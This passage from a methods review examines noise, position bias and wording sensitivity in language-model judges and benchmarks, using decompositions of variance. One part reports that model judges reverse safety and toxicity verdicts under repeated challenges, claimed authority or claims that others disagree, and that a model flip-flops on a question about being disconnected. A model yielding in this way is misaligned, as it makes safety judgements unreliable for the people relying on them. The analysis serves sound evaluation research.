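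It is less clear that the bias is human-like. In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues, whose work Rupprecht and colleagues extended, compared nine models with people and found that the models generally didn't reproduce people's response biases. The models' answers also changed in response to alterations, such as typing errors, that didn't significantly affect people's answers.

The direction of the bias also varies. In Huang's moral dilemmas, both Gemini models favoured the answer printed first, while every Claude model with a sizeable position effect favoured the one printed last. With other pairs of labels, the same model could favour the opposite position. Researchers therefore can't safely use an estimate of recency bias from one experiment to correct the results of another.

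### The Coin Flip Judge

Position matters most when a model compares two things, because one of them must come first. Developers often use models to judge which of two responses to a request is better, and use the verdicts to rank models and as training data. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave 29 such comparisons to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times each at temperature 1. The models could answer A, B or tie.

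Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. It averaged 13.6% across the two judges, but the questions fell into two groups, with an average of 2.9% on 14 of the 29 questions and 23.6% on the other 15. The highest rate for a single judge was 56%, on a reasoning question where the most common verdict was a tie.

According to the paper, these figures mean that about one verdict in seven would change if someone repeated the evaluation. The true figure is higher, because the first run may itself be unusual. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate is 13.3%, but its published rates imply that two runs disagree at least 18% of the time.

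These comparisons were hard by design. When the judges scored each response separately out of 10, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4, so the two responses were often close in quality. A judge that must choose between two equally good responses can hardly avoid being inconsistent, and a tie may be the better answer. Judges would probably be more consistent if one response were clearly worse.

Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the response shown first. That response won the majority of runs on 21 of the 29 questions (72%). If neither position had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur only 2.4% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini the figure was 17 of 29, which is compatible with chance.

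However, the paper is inconsistent about what A means. Its results define A as the response shown first, while its limitations section defines A as the response GPT-4o-mini wrote and B as the one GPT-4o wrote. The order was random in each run, so A can't have been both. If A was the response shown first, the result indicates a strong position bias. On ten questions GPT-4o-mini chose A in all 50 runs, so it must have picked whichever response came first, regardless of content. If A was GPT-4o-mini's own response, the random order would have averaged out any effect of position, and the 72% could mean that the judge preferred its own style or that its responses were better.

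The same ambiguity affects the results at temperature 0, where the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical effects in the hosted service. But if the labels A and B stayed with the same responses while the order was still random, a judge that always chose the first response shown would split its votes evenly even without numerical noise. One question did have a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0.

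### A swap test

Separating position from noise requires keeping the two orders apart. Call the responses X and Y, and run the comparison several times with X first and several times with Y first. Let p₁ be the share of runs that choose X when it comes first, and p₂ the share that choose X when it comes second. Then

position effect = p₁ − p₂

average preference for X = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

Huang uses the same sum and difference to separate a model's moral views from the effects of the answer format. Four imaginary judges show why both are necessary:

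| Judge | Chooses X when first | Chooses X when second | Average | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers X | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always picks the first response | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Prefers X but leans towards the first | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30 points |

If an experimenter randomises the order and records only how often X wins, the second judge, which has no noise, looks identical to the third, whose verdicts are pure noise. Repeating the comparison with the order fixed reveals the difference, because the second judge never changes its verdict.

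As with wording, counting flips would make the last judge's position effect look small, because runs in opposite orders disagree only 9 percentage points more often than runs in the same order. Measuring the effect itself with a standard error of 9 percentage points takes about 40 runs in each order.

Few experimenters can run every comparison 80 times, but those with many comparisons can estimate the position effect by running each one twice, once in each order. If the last judge faced 100 pairs like this one, it would on average choose whichever response came first for 36 pairs, whichever came second for 6, and the same response in both orders for 58. Noise adds equally to the 36 and the 6, so the difference, 30, is the position effect. Reporting all 42 inconsistent pairs as position bias would overstate it. The coin-tossing judge, which has no position bias, would be inconsistent on an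 average of 50 pairs.

### What counterbalancing leaves

Putting X first in half of the runs and Y first in the other half stops position from favouring either one overall. It doesn't reduce the noise between runs, which takes more runs to reduce. Yagubyan found that, on average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% probability of matching the verdict of all 50. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs were too few to reach that level. Adding runs in a fixed order makes the verdict more repeatable but doesn't reduce its bias.

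Counterbalancing can also hide a real preference. Suppose a judge would choose response X 73% of the time if position had no influence, but strongly favours whichever response comes first. In the model that Huang fits, position raises or lowers the underlying score by a fixed amount, and a curve like the softmax formula turns the score into a probability. If the preference for X is worth 1 on that scale and position is worth 4, the judge chooses X 99.3% of the time when it comes first and 4.7% when it comes second. The average is 52%, so a clear preference looks almost like a tie. A strongly biased judge therefore gives less information even after a perfect correction, and replacing it may be better than averaging its answers.

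Swapping cancels only the effects of whatever the experimenter swaps. If the first response is always labelled A, exchanging the responses can't show whether the judge favours the first position or the letter A. Separating the two effects requires four arrangements, so that each response appears in each position under each letter. Counterbalancing yes/no questions didn't reveal GPT-5.6 Luna's preference for affirming, because every version still had an answer that affirmed something. Huang found this preference in all 15 combinations of label pair and reasoning setting, so it wasn't specific to the letters A and B.

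### Scoring several criteria together

Question order and option order come together when a model marks one piece of writing on several criteria. It can give all the scores in one reply, which is cheaper, or score each criterion in a separate request. In a joint reply, the model predicts each score from a text that already contains the earlier ones. A generous mark for clarity may then raise the mark for originality, much as the answer about Clinton affected the answer about Gore. (The same concern applies to the order of speakers in a group discussion.)

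Camuffo and colleagues compared the two methods over 30 runs each. Many of the scores shifted by more than noise could explain, though most of the shifts were small to moderate. Repeating a test on the same material shows that an effect is real for that material, but not how large it would be for other texts or which scores are better. Separate requests prevent one score from influencing the next, but they aren't suitable when the scores depend on one another, such as percentages that must add up to 100.

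The order of the criteria can also affect a judge's scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this on stories marked on six criteria and summaries marked on four. It found that correcting for the order of the possible scores, such as 1 to 5 or 5 to 1, can still leave a bias from the order of the criteria.

Six criteria have 720 possible orders, far too many to run for every story. Six orders are enough to put each criterion in each position once, and repeatedly moving the first criterion to the end of the list produces them. However, most criteria keep the same neighbours. If clarity comes just before originality in the starting list, it will do so in five of the six lists, and if a high mark for clarity raises the next mark, originality will benefit in all five. Running the six lists backwards as well puts originality just before clarity equally often, and brings the total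 to 12 requests per story.

Varying the order of the criteria would also help to explain why joint and separate scores differ. No earlier scores can influence the first criterion in a joint reply, so if its score differs from the one in a separate request, merely mentioning the other criteria must have had an effect. If a criterion's score changes only when it comes later in the list, the earlier scores or its position are more likely to be responsible.

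## Dividing the variation between wording and chance

An experimenter who can make 100 requests could send one wording of a question 100 times, or ten wordings ten times each. The better choice depends on how much the answers vary between wordings and how much between runs of the same wording. Psychologists developed generalizability theory to answer such questions about tests marked by human raters. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that applies the theory to language models, agreement between repeated runs shows only that a score is repeatable for that prompt and model.

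### Items, wordings and runs

Suppose that a model answers many questions, or items, each in several wordings and with several runs of each wording. Its answer in run k of wording j of item i is

Yᵢⱼₖ = m + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

where m is the overall average, a is the item's distance from that average, b is the wording's distance from the item's average, and e is whatever chance adds in one run. The variances of the three terms add up to the total variance, which is the law of total variance applied twice. Call the variance between wordings s_w and the variance between runs s_r.

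Now take a single item and average the answers over P wordings with R runs each. The average contains P separate wording terms, so averaging divides their variance by P. It contains PR separate run terms, so averaging divides theirs by PR:

variance of the average = s_w/P + s_r/(PR)

R appears only in the second part, so extra runs of the same wordings do nothing about the first.

For example, suppose that three out of every four possible wordings always get a yes, while the fourth gets a yes 60% of the time. The average is 90%. Most wordings are 10 points above it and the rest are 30 points below, so s_w = 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.03. Only the last kind of wording has any run-to-run noise, so s_r = 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06. An experimenter who picks wordings at random could spend 100 requests in these ways:

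| Wordings | Runs of each | Variance of the average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.03 + 0.0006 = 0.0306 | 17.5 points |
| 10 | 10 | 0.003 + 0.0006 = 0.0036 | 6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0003 + 0.0006 = 0.0009 | 3 points |

An experimenter who uses only one wording will see either 100% yes or roughly 60%, depending on the wording, and never anything close to 90%. Running that prompt a hundred times makes the wrong figure look precise but cannot remove the framing effect.

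Using 100 wordings once each gives the best average, but the data can't show that 0.03 of the answers' 0.09 variance is due to wording and 0.06 to chance. Estimating the split requires running some wordings at least twice.

The formula also assumes that the wordings are a random sample of those that people might use. If all ten describe the chance of success, averaging them does not remove the effect of gain wording. Averaging also does not help a user who asks only once, because the answer still depends on a single wording.

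*Measured or Real?* (2026) measured how difficult school science questions were for each of 15 models, using 32 configurations that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured difficulty that reflects real differences between questions. It was at most 0.65 under a single configuration, and at least 0.85 for the average of all 32 in every model that did better than guessing. If g is the reliability of one configuration, the reliability of the average of 32 is 32g/(1 + 31g), which reaches 0.85 when g is only 0.15.

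The main source of variation in accuracy differed even between two very similar models. The number of worked examples accounted for 73% of the variance between configurations in Qwen2.5-0.5B, while wording accounted for 71% in its predecessor, Qwen2-0.5B.

### When each wording runs only once

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from eight public benchmarks without changing the right answers. They added typing errors, split and merged words, put strings of quotation marks or spaces around the prompt, inserted personas or emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. They then divided the variance in whether each model answered correctly into variance between different questions and variance between versions of the same question. Versions of the same question accounted for about half of the total variance for most open models, and more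 than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

They describe this share as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt because they ran each version of a question only once. Their derivation splits the variation into parts for items, prompts and runs, but they drop the part for runs by assuming that nearly deterministic settings leave almost no noise. Any noise that remains is counted as sensitivity to the prompt.

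Temperature 0 can also raise wording's share of the variance, because it turns small shifts across 50% into complete reversals. If half the wordings give a 55% probability of yes and the other half give 45%, wording accounts for 1% of the variance at temperature 1 (s_w is 0.0025 and s_r is 0.2475) and all of it at temperature 0.

Guessing may explain why more than half the variance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was within items, since a model that is guessing will often change its answer when the prompt changes. Romanou and colleagues suggest instead that models have become similarly competent on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so they now differ mainly in robustness. That seems more plausible for MMLU than for GPQA, where the smaller models they tested would often have to guess.

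Many of the alterations also do more damage than an ordinary rewording. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting typing errors. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost under the most harmful alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
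| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm except in GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by tidying their wording. But gains and losses can cancel out in an average, so these figures don't show how many answers changed. A split for the paraphrases alone would be the most relevant figure for framing effects, but the published shares pool them with everything else.

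The alterations matter for comparing models even when the average loss is small. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

### Shares of an average

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a much smaller figure for the same benchmark, MMLU. All the terms involving the prompt together contributed 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the instructions.

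One reason for the gap is that Messing's shares refer to the variance of a test's final average, while those in Brittlebench refer to single answers. An average over many items contains even more runs, so most of the run-to-run noise disappears. Suppose that the variance between items is 0.11, that s_w and s_r are 0.03 and 0.06 as before, and that each wording affects each item independently. With 200 items, four wordings of each and eight runs per wording, the shares change as follows:

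| Source | Variance of one answer | Share | Variance of the average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.11 | 55% | 0.11/200 | 92% |
| Wording | 0.03 | 15% | 0.03/800 | 6% |
| Run | 0.06 | 30% | 0.06/6,400 | 2% |

The model is equally sensitive to wording in both columns. The last column suits a researcher who wants a precise test score, but a user deciding whether to trust one reply needs the shares for a single answer.

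Messing also used the same few versions of the instructions for every item, as most benchmarks do. If an instruction makes a model slightly stricter, it does so on every item, so adding items won't average the effect out. Only adding wordings reduces this part of the variance. Messing demonstrated this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies, but used models as judges instead of the voters. The target was the average over three judges and five prompts. With one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the target about as often as it should for 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time for 2,000, because the extra comparisons narrowed the interval around the answer for that one judge and prompt.

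Sometimes the wording of a prompt matters less than which model acts as judge. In a safety test where three models judged 141 replies, the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the prompt alone contributed less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% came from combinations of prompt and judge. A rewording that makes one judge stricter and another more lenient has almost no effect on their average, but it would matter to someone who used only one of them.

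These results support using few repeats. In simulations on MMLU, asking each question three times with one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget to add questions first and then prompts.

### Survey answers and uses for a bottle

Researchers sometimes give models surveys of human values and use the answers to place the models on a map beside real countries. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested whether these positions are precise enough to interpret. They asked 12 models ten questions, including ones about happiness, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. To measure noise, they ran one prompt with ten seeds, the numbers that start the random draw. To measure sensitivity to wording, they kept the question fixed and used 30 introductions, combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with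 ten descriptions such as "an average human being" or "a typical person".

For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation across seeds + standard deviation across introductions) / standard deviation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid cases (42%), which Nguyen and Ahmad take to mean that noise outweighs any differences between models. But their formula adds the standard deviations of the two noise sources, and for independent sources the variances should be added instead. If each noise source has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the signal has a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a ratio of 1.2, while the square root of 0.6² + 0.6² gives only 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the larger figure deliberately, as a cautious upper limit. It can exceed the correct value by at most 41%, so the 14 cases with a ratio above 2 would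 stay above 1 after correction, but some of the other 35 might not.

Other features of the design can raise or lower the ratio. The OpenAI models answered each introduction once at their default temperature, so run-to-run noise counts twice, once in each standard deviation. Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings, which removes this noise, so its ratios are probably too low. A ratio can also be high simply because the models agree with one another, which makes the signal small.

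The ratio applies to a single answer. Averaging over 30 independent wordings would make the typical error due to wording about 5.5 times smaller, so a model's average position could be fairly precise even where one answer isn't. But the 30 introductions aren't independent, because they use only three tones, with ten introductions in each. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. A researcher who averaged over ten neutral introductions would miss this effect, as would one who repeated a single prompt.

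Creative tasks show how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. In Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 12 models listed uses for a plastic bottle. Each model answered ten prompts 100 times, and an automated system rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5. The researchers divided the variance like this:

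| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Combination of prompt and model | 12% | 11% |
| Run | 11% | 34% |

The 36% is not a framing effect, because some of the prompts asked for something different, such as avoiding generic ideas, and one told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Three of these prompts raised originality, while the four with minor changes, such as rephrasing or random spelling errors, scored about the same as the basic prompt. If Haase and colleagues had used only those four and the basic prompt, the prompt's share would presumably have been far smaller. None of the ten prompts asked for a particular number of ideas, which helps to explain why they had so little influence on how many the model produced.

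The low share for runs also needs careful interpretation, because a reply's originality score is the average over all its ideas, typically nearly 50, which cancels out much of the chance variation between them. The number of ideas is a single count with no such averaging. Haase and colleagues give a narrow margin of error for the prompt's share of the variation in originality, from 35.8% to 37.1%, but they calculated it by resampling the runs of these ten prompts, so it doesn't show how the share would change with ten other prompts.

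Even prompts that ask for different approaches can account for only a small share of the variation. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared a basic prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitated the use of retrieved documents. The choice of prompt accounted for little of the variance compared with other sources.

### Subtracting the noise

A direct estimate of a wording effect has its own difficulty. If an experimenter averages several runs of each wording and squares the difference between the averages, chance makes the result too large. With n runs of each wording,

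expected squared difference = (true difference)² + (variance of first wording + variance of second wording)/n

For a model that says yes 80% of the time under one wording and 60% under another, the true squared difference is 0.04. With 20 runs of each wording, noise adds (0.16 + 0.24)/20 = 0.02 on average, so the measured squared difference averages 0.06, which corresponds to a shift of about 24 points instead of 20. With the same number of runs, a model that says yes 70% of the time under both wordings would appear to shift by about 14 points.

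Caspar Oesterheld used a correction for this in an experiment that a colleague reposted on the discussion forum LessWrong. Models rated critiques of arguments on philosophical and other conceptual questions, and Oesterheld compared the ratings of each critique with those of a slightly reworded version. Models drafted the 398 reworded critiques, Oesterheld approved them by hand, and each version received 20 to 40 ratings. The correction estimates the two variances from the repeated ratings and subtracts the last term of the formula. For yes/no answers, the result equals cross-wording disagreement minus same-wording disagreement.

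The estimate for one pair can be negative, which is impossible for a real squared difference, but the errors cancel out over many pairs. Keeping only the positive estimates, or setting negative ones to zero, would bring the bias back.

A judge that gives everything nearly the same rating would look consistent. Oesterheld therefore took a measure of how much a judge's ratings differ between equivalent critiques and divided it by the variance of the judge's ratings across the whole collection. This ratio can still favour a judge that often gives extreme scores, because extreme scores increase the overall variance without making it harder to give a reworded critique the same rating.

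Oesterheld asked whether consistency could indicate competence in subjects without an answer key. Across 32 models, those that agreed less with the collection's reference ratings were somewhat less consistent. The correlation was 0.38 without one small Qwen model, which was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst, and 0.19 with it. Across 116 random combinations of prompt and temperature for GPT-5 Nano, the correlation was 0.24, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In a similar test of Claude Haiku 3, it was only 0.03. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model, was among the most consistent of all. Choosing the most consistent judge would be a poor way to find the best one, though a large inconsistency is a reason to distrust a judge's ratings.

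### How much comes from the scoring

All these methods depend on the recorded answers being accurate. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity arises when software turns a model's reply into a score. A program may look for a letter in a fixed place and mark a correct reply wrong because the model wrote out the answer instead. Another common method, likelihood scoring, ignores the reply and records whichever listed option the model gives the highest probability. If the prompt leads the model to begin with other words, all those probabilities may be tiny, and their ranking may have little to do with what the model would go on to write.

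Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates with different instructions and answer formats. With likelihood scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged the replies by comparing them with the right answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation, so it was probably 1.7.) The rankings of four open models under different templates had an average correlation with one another of 0.30 when likelihood scoring was used and 0.92 when the judge was used.

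The judge's verdicts closely matched those of human raters, and a second judge from another company gave almost the same results, so the first judge wasn't simply generous. Careful rules worked as well as a judge on a mathematics benchmark, where the software could recognise equivalent expressions, so the problem is crude matching rather than automatic scoring in general.

Messing's MMLU experiment is perhaps the clearest example of the problem. A fifth version of the prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter. As a result, many replies ran on until the length limit cut them off. Messing excluded this version, but including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Brittlebench may have a milder form of the same problem, because its software accepts only an answer inside a special tag. If a row of quotation marks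 makes a small model omit the tag, even a correct answer gets no credit.

Hua and colleagues' own human ratings show that some sensitivity remains after the scoring is fixed. For each benchmark, raters marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. In 73% of the questions, the replies were either all right or all wrong. In the other 27%, at least one template changed the outcome, and on GPQA this happened in 48% of questions. Average accuracy stays nearly constant despite these changes because gains and losses cancel out.

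With 12 templates, a question has many chances to produce an odd result, so the 27% exaggerates how often two templates disagree. The paper's agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa, avoids this problem. For right-or-wrong answers, one minus kappa is roughly the share of total variance that lies within items, which Romanou and colleagues also report. This share is between 21% and 33% on the six benchmarks, well below the half that Brittlebench found for most open models, but not negligible. It is an upper bound on the share due to wording, since each template ran only once, at temperature 0.

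Scoring errors are much less likely to explain the results of the experiments on advice. In the FrameBench repeat test, answers to opposite wordings disagreed far more often than answers to identical ones. Models answered in a fixed format, and there was no answer key to match. Scoring errors could explain the result only if the software misread replies to loss wording as more cautious than they were. The contradictions between positive and negated questions also came from plain yes/no answers. Scoring errors could more easily have affected the results for the retold moral dilemmas where models answered without instructions, because those replies were sorted by a second model that often disagreed with human raters.

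The 12 templates that Hua and colleagues used vary the instructions and the answer format but not the question itself, and most of the questions have a known answer. A model could give the same answers with all 12 templates and still give more cautious advice about an investment when told it has a 40% chance of not working out than when told it has a 60% chance of working out.

### Equivalent prompts inside a model

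A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and it uses the last one to predict the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the hidden states of prompts that mean the same thing. If h₀ and h₁ are the states for two such prompts at some layer, and the states are close together, then

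|difference in log probability| ≤ size of gradient × distance between h₀ and h₁

approximately. The gradient measures how strongly the predicted probability responds to a small change in the hidden state. If equivalent prompts moved together as they passed through the layers, the right-hand side would shrink and the model would have to treat them almost alike.

Liu and Chu found the opposite in 11 small models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to compensate, so the upper limit rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Their explanation is that a language model isn't trained to group equivalent prompts, so it learns from each text separately and may learn one wording better than another.

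The comparison isn't quite fair, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's states to a fixed length before measuring distances, but their formula for language models uses unscaled states. Hidden states tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so part of the increase may be a change of scale. A high limit also allows a large difference without guaranteeing one, and the approximation is least reliable when the states are far apart.

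An intervention gives more direct evidence. Liu and Chu ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. They then measured how far the log probability of the correct answer still differed from its value under the other prompt. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference fell from 2.49 without a swap to 1.66 with a swap a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 three-quarters of the way through. With the latest swap, a typical gap in probability fell from a factor of 12 to a factor of two. This confirms that the difference between the states carries the effect of the wording, but the result is unsurprising because a late swap leaves few layers in which the predictions can separate again.

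The results also depend on likelihoods, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies to them. Some of Liu and Chu's 12 templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a letter, while others stop after the options. Without such a cue, a model may be more likely to begin its reply with a word such as "The", which lowers the probability of the correct letter even if the model would give the same answer. This could be why, for most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in raw scores than the question did.

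That problem affects a separate comparison of types of change less, because the comparison used only distances between hidden states. Typing errors usually moved the states furthest, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. Liu and Chu point out that a typing error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. The order fits the Brittlebench results, where damaged words generally reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did.

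A model needs to represent equivalent prompts differently, because a user may ask it to quote or edit the exact wording. This becomes a problem when the wording also affects the verdict. For framing effects, swapping the hidden states of a gain wording and a loss wording could show at which layer that happens. All 11 models had at most 4 billion parameters and some date from 2019, so the test would be most useful on a larger, more recent open model.

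## One model that reasons longer or is asked to reconsider

A single model can deliberate by writing out more reasoning before it answers, or by answering first and reconsidering when someone questions the answer. Either method could reduce the effect of chance by giving the model an opportunity to correct mistakes, or increase it by giving the model more opportunities to make them.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied longer reasoning by splitting models' errors into bias and variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has bias, and a model that is wrong in some runs and right in others has variance. They define

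error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

where the totals cover all the questions. The measure is 0 if the model repeats every error in every run, and 1 if the errors are all chance departures from answers that are right on average.

In the version based on squared distances, the variance for one question is the chance that two runs give different answers, and the error is twice the share of wrong answers. If a model is right in 90% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the rest, two runs differ 18% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.18/0.20, or 0.9. The model answered each question three times with each of ten random sets of worked examples, so the variance includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as run-to-run noise.

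### Long reasoning and large budgets

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on GPQA and MMLU. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model wrote more reasoning on average. In the Qwen3 family, this increase was almost the same at every model size, although the larger models were more accurate.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the experiment is not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. But Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. For each GPQA question, they split a model's runs at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

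Short and long runs can have the same accuracy but different error-incoherence. Suppose a model always gets one question right and another wrong in its short runs, but gets each right half the time in its long runs. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short runs and 0.5 for the long ones.

Even this comparison doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, since a run may be long because the model got stuck and tried several approaches. Changing the reasoning budget is a better test because the experimenter sets it. The budgets were low, medium or high for the OpenAI models, and ranged from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet.

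An unusually long chain of reasoning therefore suggests that another run might give a different answer, but asking for more reasoning doesn't seem to make the answers noisier. Hägele and colleagues think that larger budgets help models to backtrack and correct errors. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3's reasoning, but the results were inconclusive. How often the models wrote "Wait" had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU the two rose together.

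### Are larger models less consistent?

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The results on GPQA were similar.

These results are easy to misread because the measure is a ratio. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as highly incoherent although it almost never errs. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the “Hot Mess” researchers, replied that the measure covers only the relative contribution of variance to error, and that the team had revised its blog post to say so throughout.

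*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a further problem. The main results in *The Hot Mess of AI* use a logarithmic version of the measure, which finds a model's average answer in a way that gives nearly all the weight to its most common one. If that answer is right, the bias practically vanishes and every error counts as variance, however rare errors are. In general,

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − share of most common answer) / (1 − share of right answer)

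The table applies both versions to a question where a model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer:

| Right | Wrong | Two runs differ | Squared version | Logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | 48% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 40% | 48% | 0.60 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 0.90 | 1 |

A model that improves from 40% right to 90% right becomes more accurate and more consistent, but its error-incoherence rises. Something like this seems to have happened in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, where error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest, while four alternative measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The larger models make fewer mistakes, and chance accounts for a larger share of those that remain, but the fall in the other measures suggests that these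 models aren't noisier.

The problem matters less for the findings about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on the questions that took more reasoning, which would normally lower the measure. The Claude and OpenAI models also gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter, so their average answers depended less on the most common answer.

### Averaging several answers

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. With E answers in a group,

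error of the average = bias² + variance/E

If the squared bias is 0.05 and the variance is 0.15, a single answer has an error of 0.20 and the average of five has an error of 0.08. Averaging more answers can't bring the error below 0.05, just as repeating one wording can't remove a framing effect.

A majority vote can be more consistent than a single answer but less accurate. If a model is right in 40% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other 60%, the majority of 11 runs is right only 25% of the time. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is also impractical for an AI system that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

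Because bias is undefined when a question has no agreed answer, the researchers measured how widely a model's answers to open-ended questions about AI safety varied in meaning. This variation generally increased with the length of the model's reasoning. On one multiple-choice question about being disconnected, which they picked as an extreme case, Sonnet switched between the two options in almost every run.

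### Asked again, challenged once, challenged ten times

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested what happens when models reconsider their judgements. Nine models judged whether replies were safe, whether texts were toxic or written by AI, and whether replies about politics hedged or refused to answer. Each of the seven such tasks had two versions, one with a two-way verdict and one with a five-point scale, for 14 versions in total. On the five-point scale, only a move of at least two points counted as a change.

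The first stage gave the models no new information. The researchers sent the same request ten times, sent it another ten times with a random string of characters that the model was told to ignore, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. They avoided paraphrases because a small change of wording can alter what a safety policy means. Averaged over these three tests, each model changed 2% to 9% of its verdicts.

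In the second stage, the models faced a single challenge to their verdict. In the third, the challenges continued for ten rounds. Some conversations repeated one kind of challenge, some mixed four kinds, and in others a second model adapted its arguments to the replies. The table shows the share of verdicts that had changed:

| Challenge | Two-way, round 1 | Two-way, round 10 | Five-point, round 1 | Five-point, round 10 |
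|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claim of expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claim that others disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixture of these | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adapted by another model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The paper's main figure for adapted challenges is higher, at 62–91% depending on the task, because it counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded.

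The first stage serves as a baseline for the other two, since it shows how often a verdict changes without any challenge. The last column here averages the six kinds of challenge, using the headline method for the adapted ones:

| Model | Reasoned before answering | Changed on identical repeats | Changed after ten rounds of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 1.1% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 2.1% | 48.9% |
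| Grok-4.1 | no | 3.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 3.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | no | 4.6% | 57.8% |
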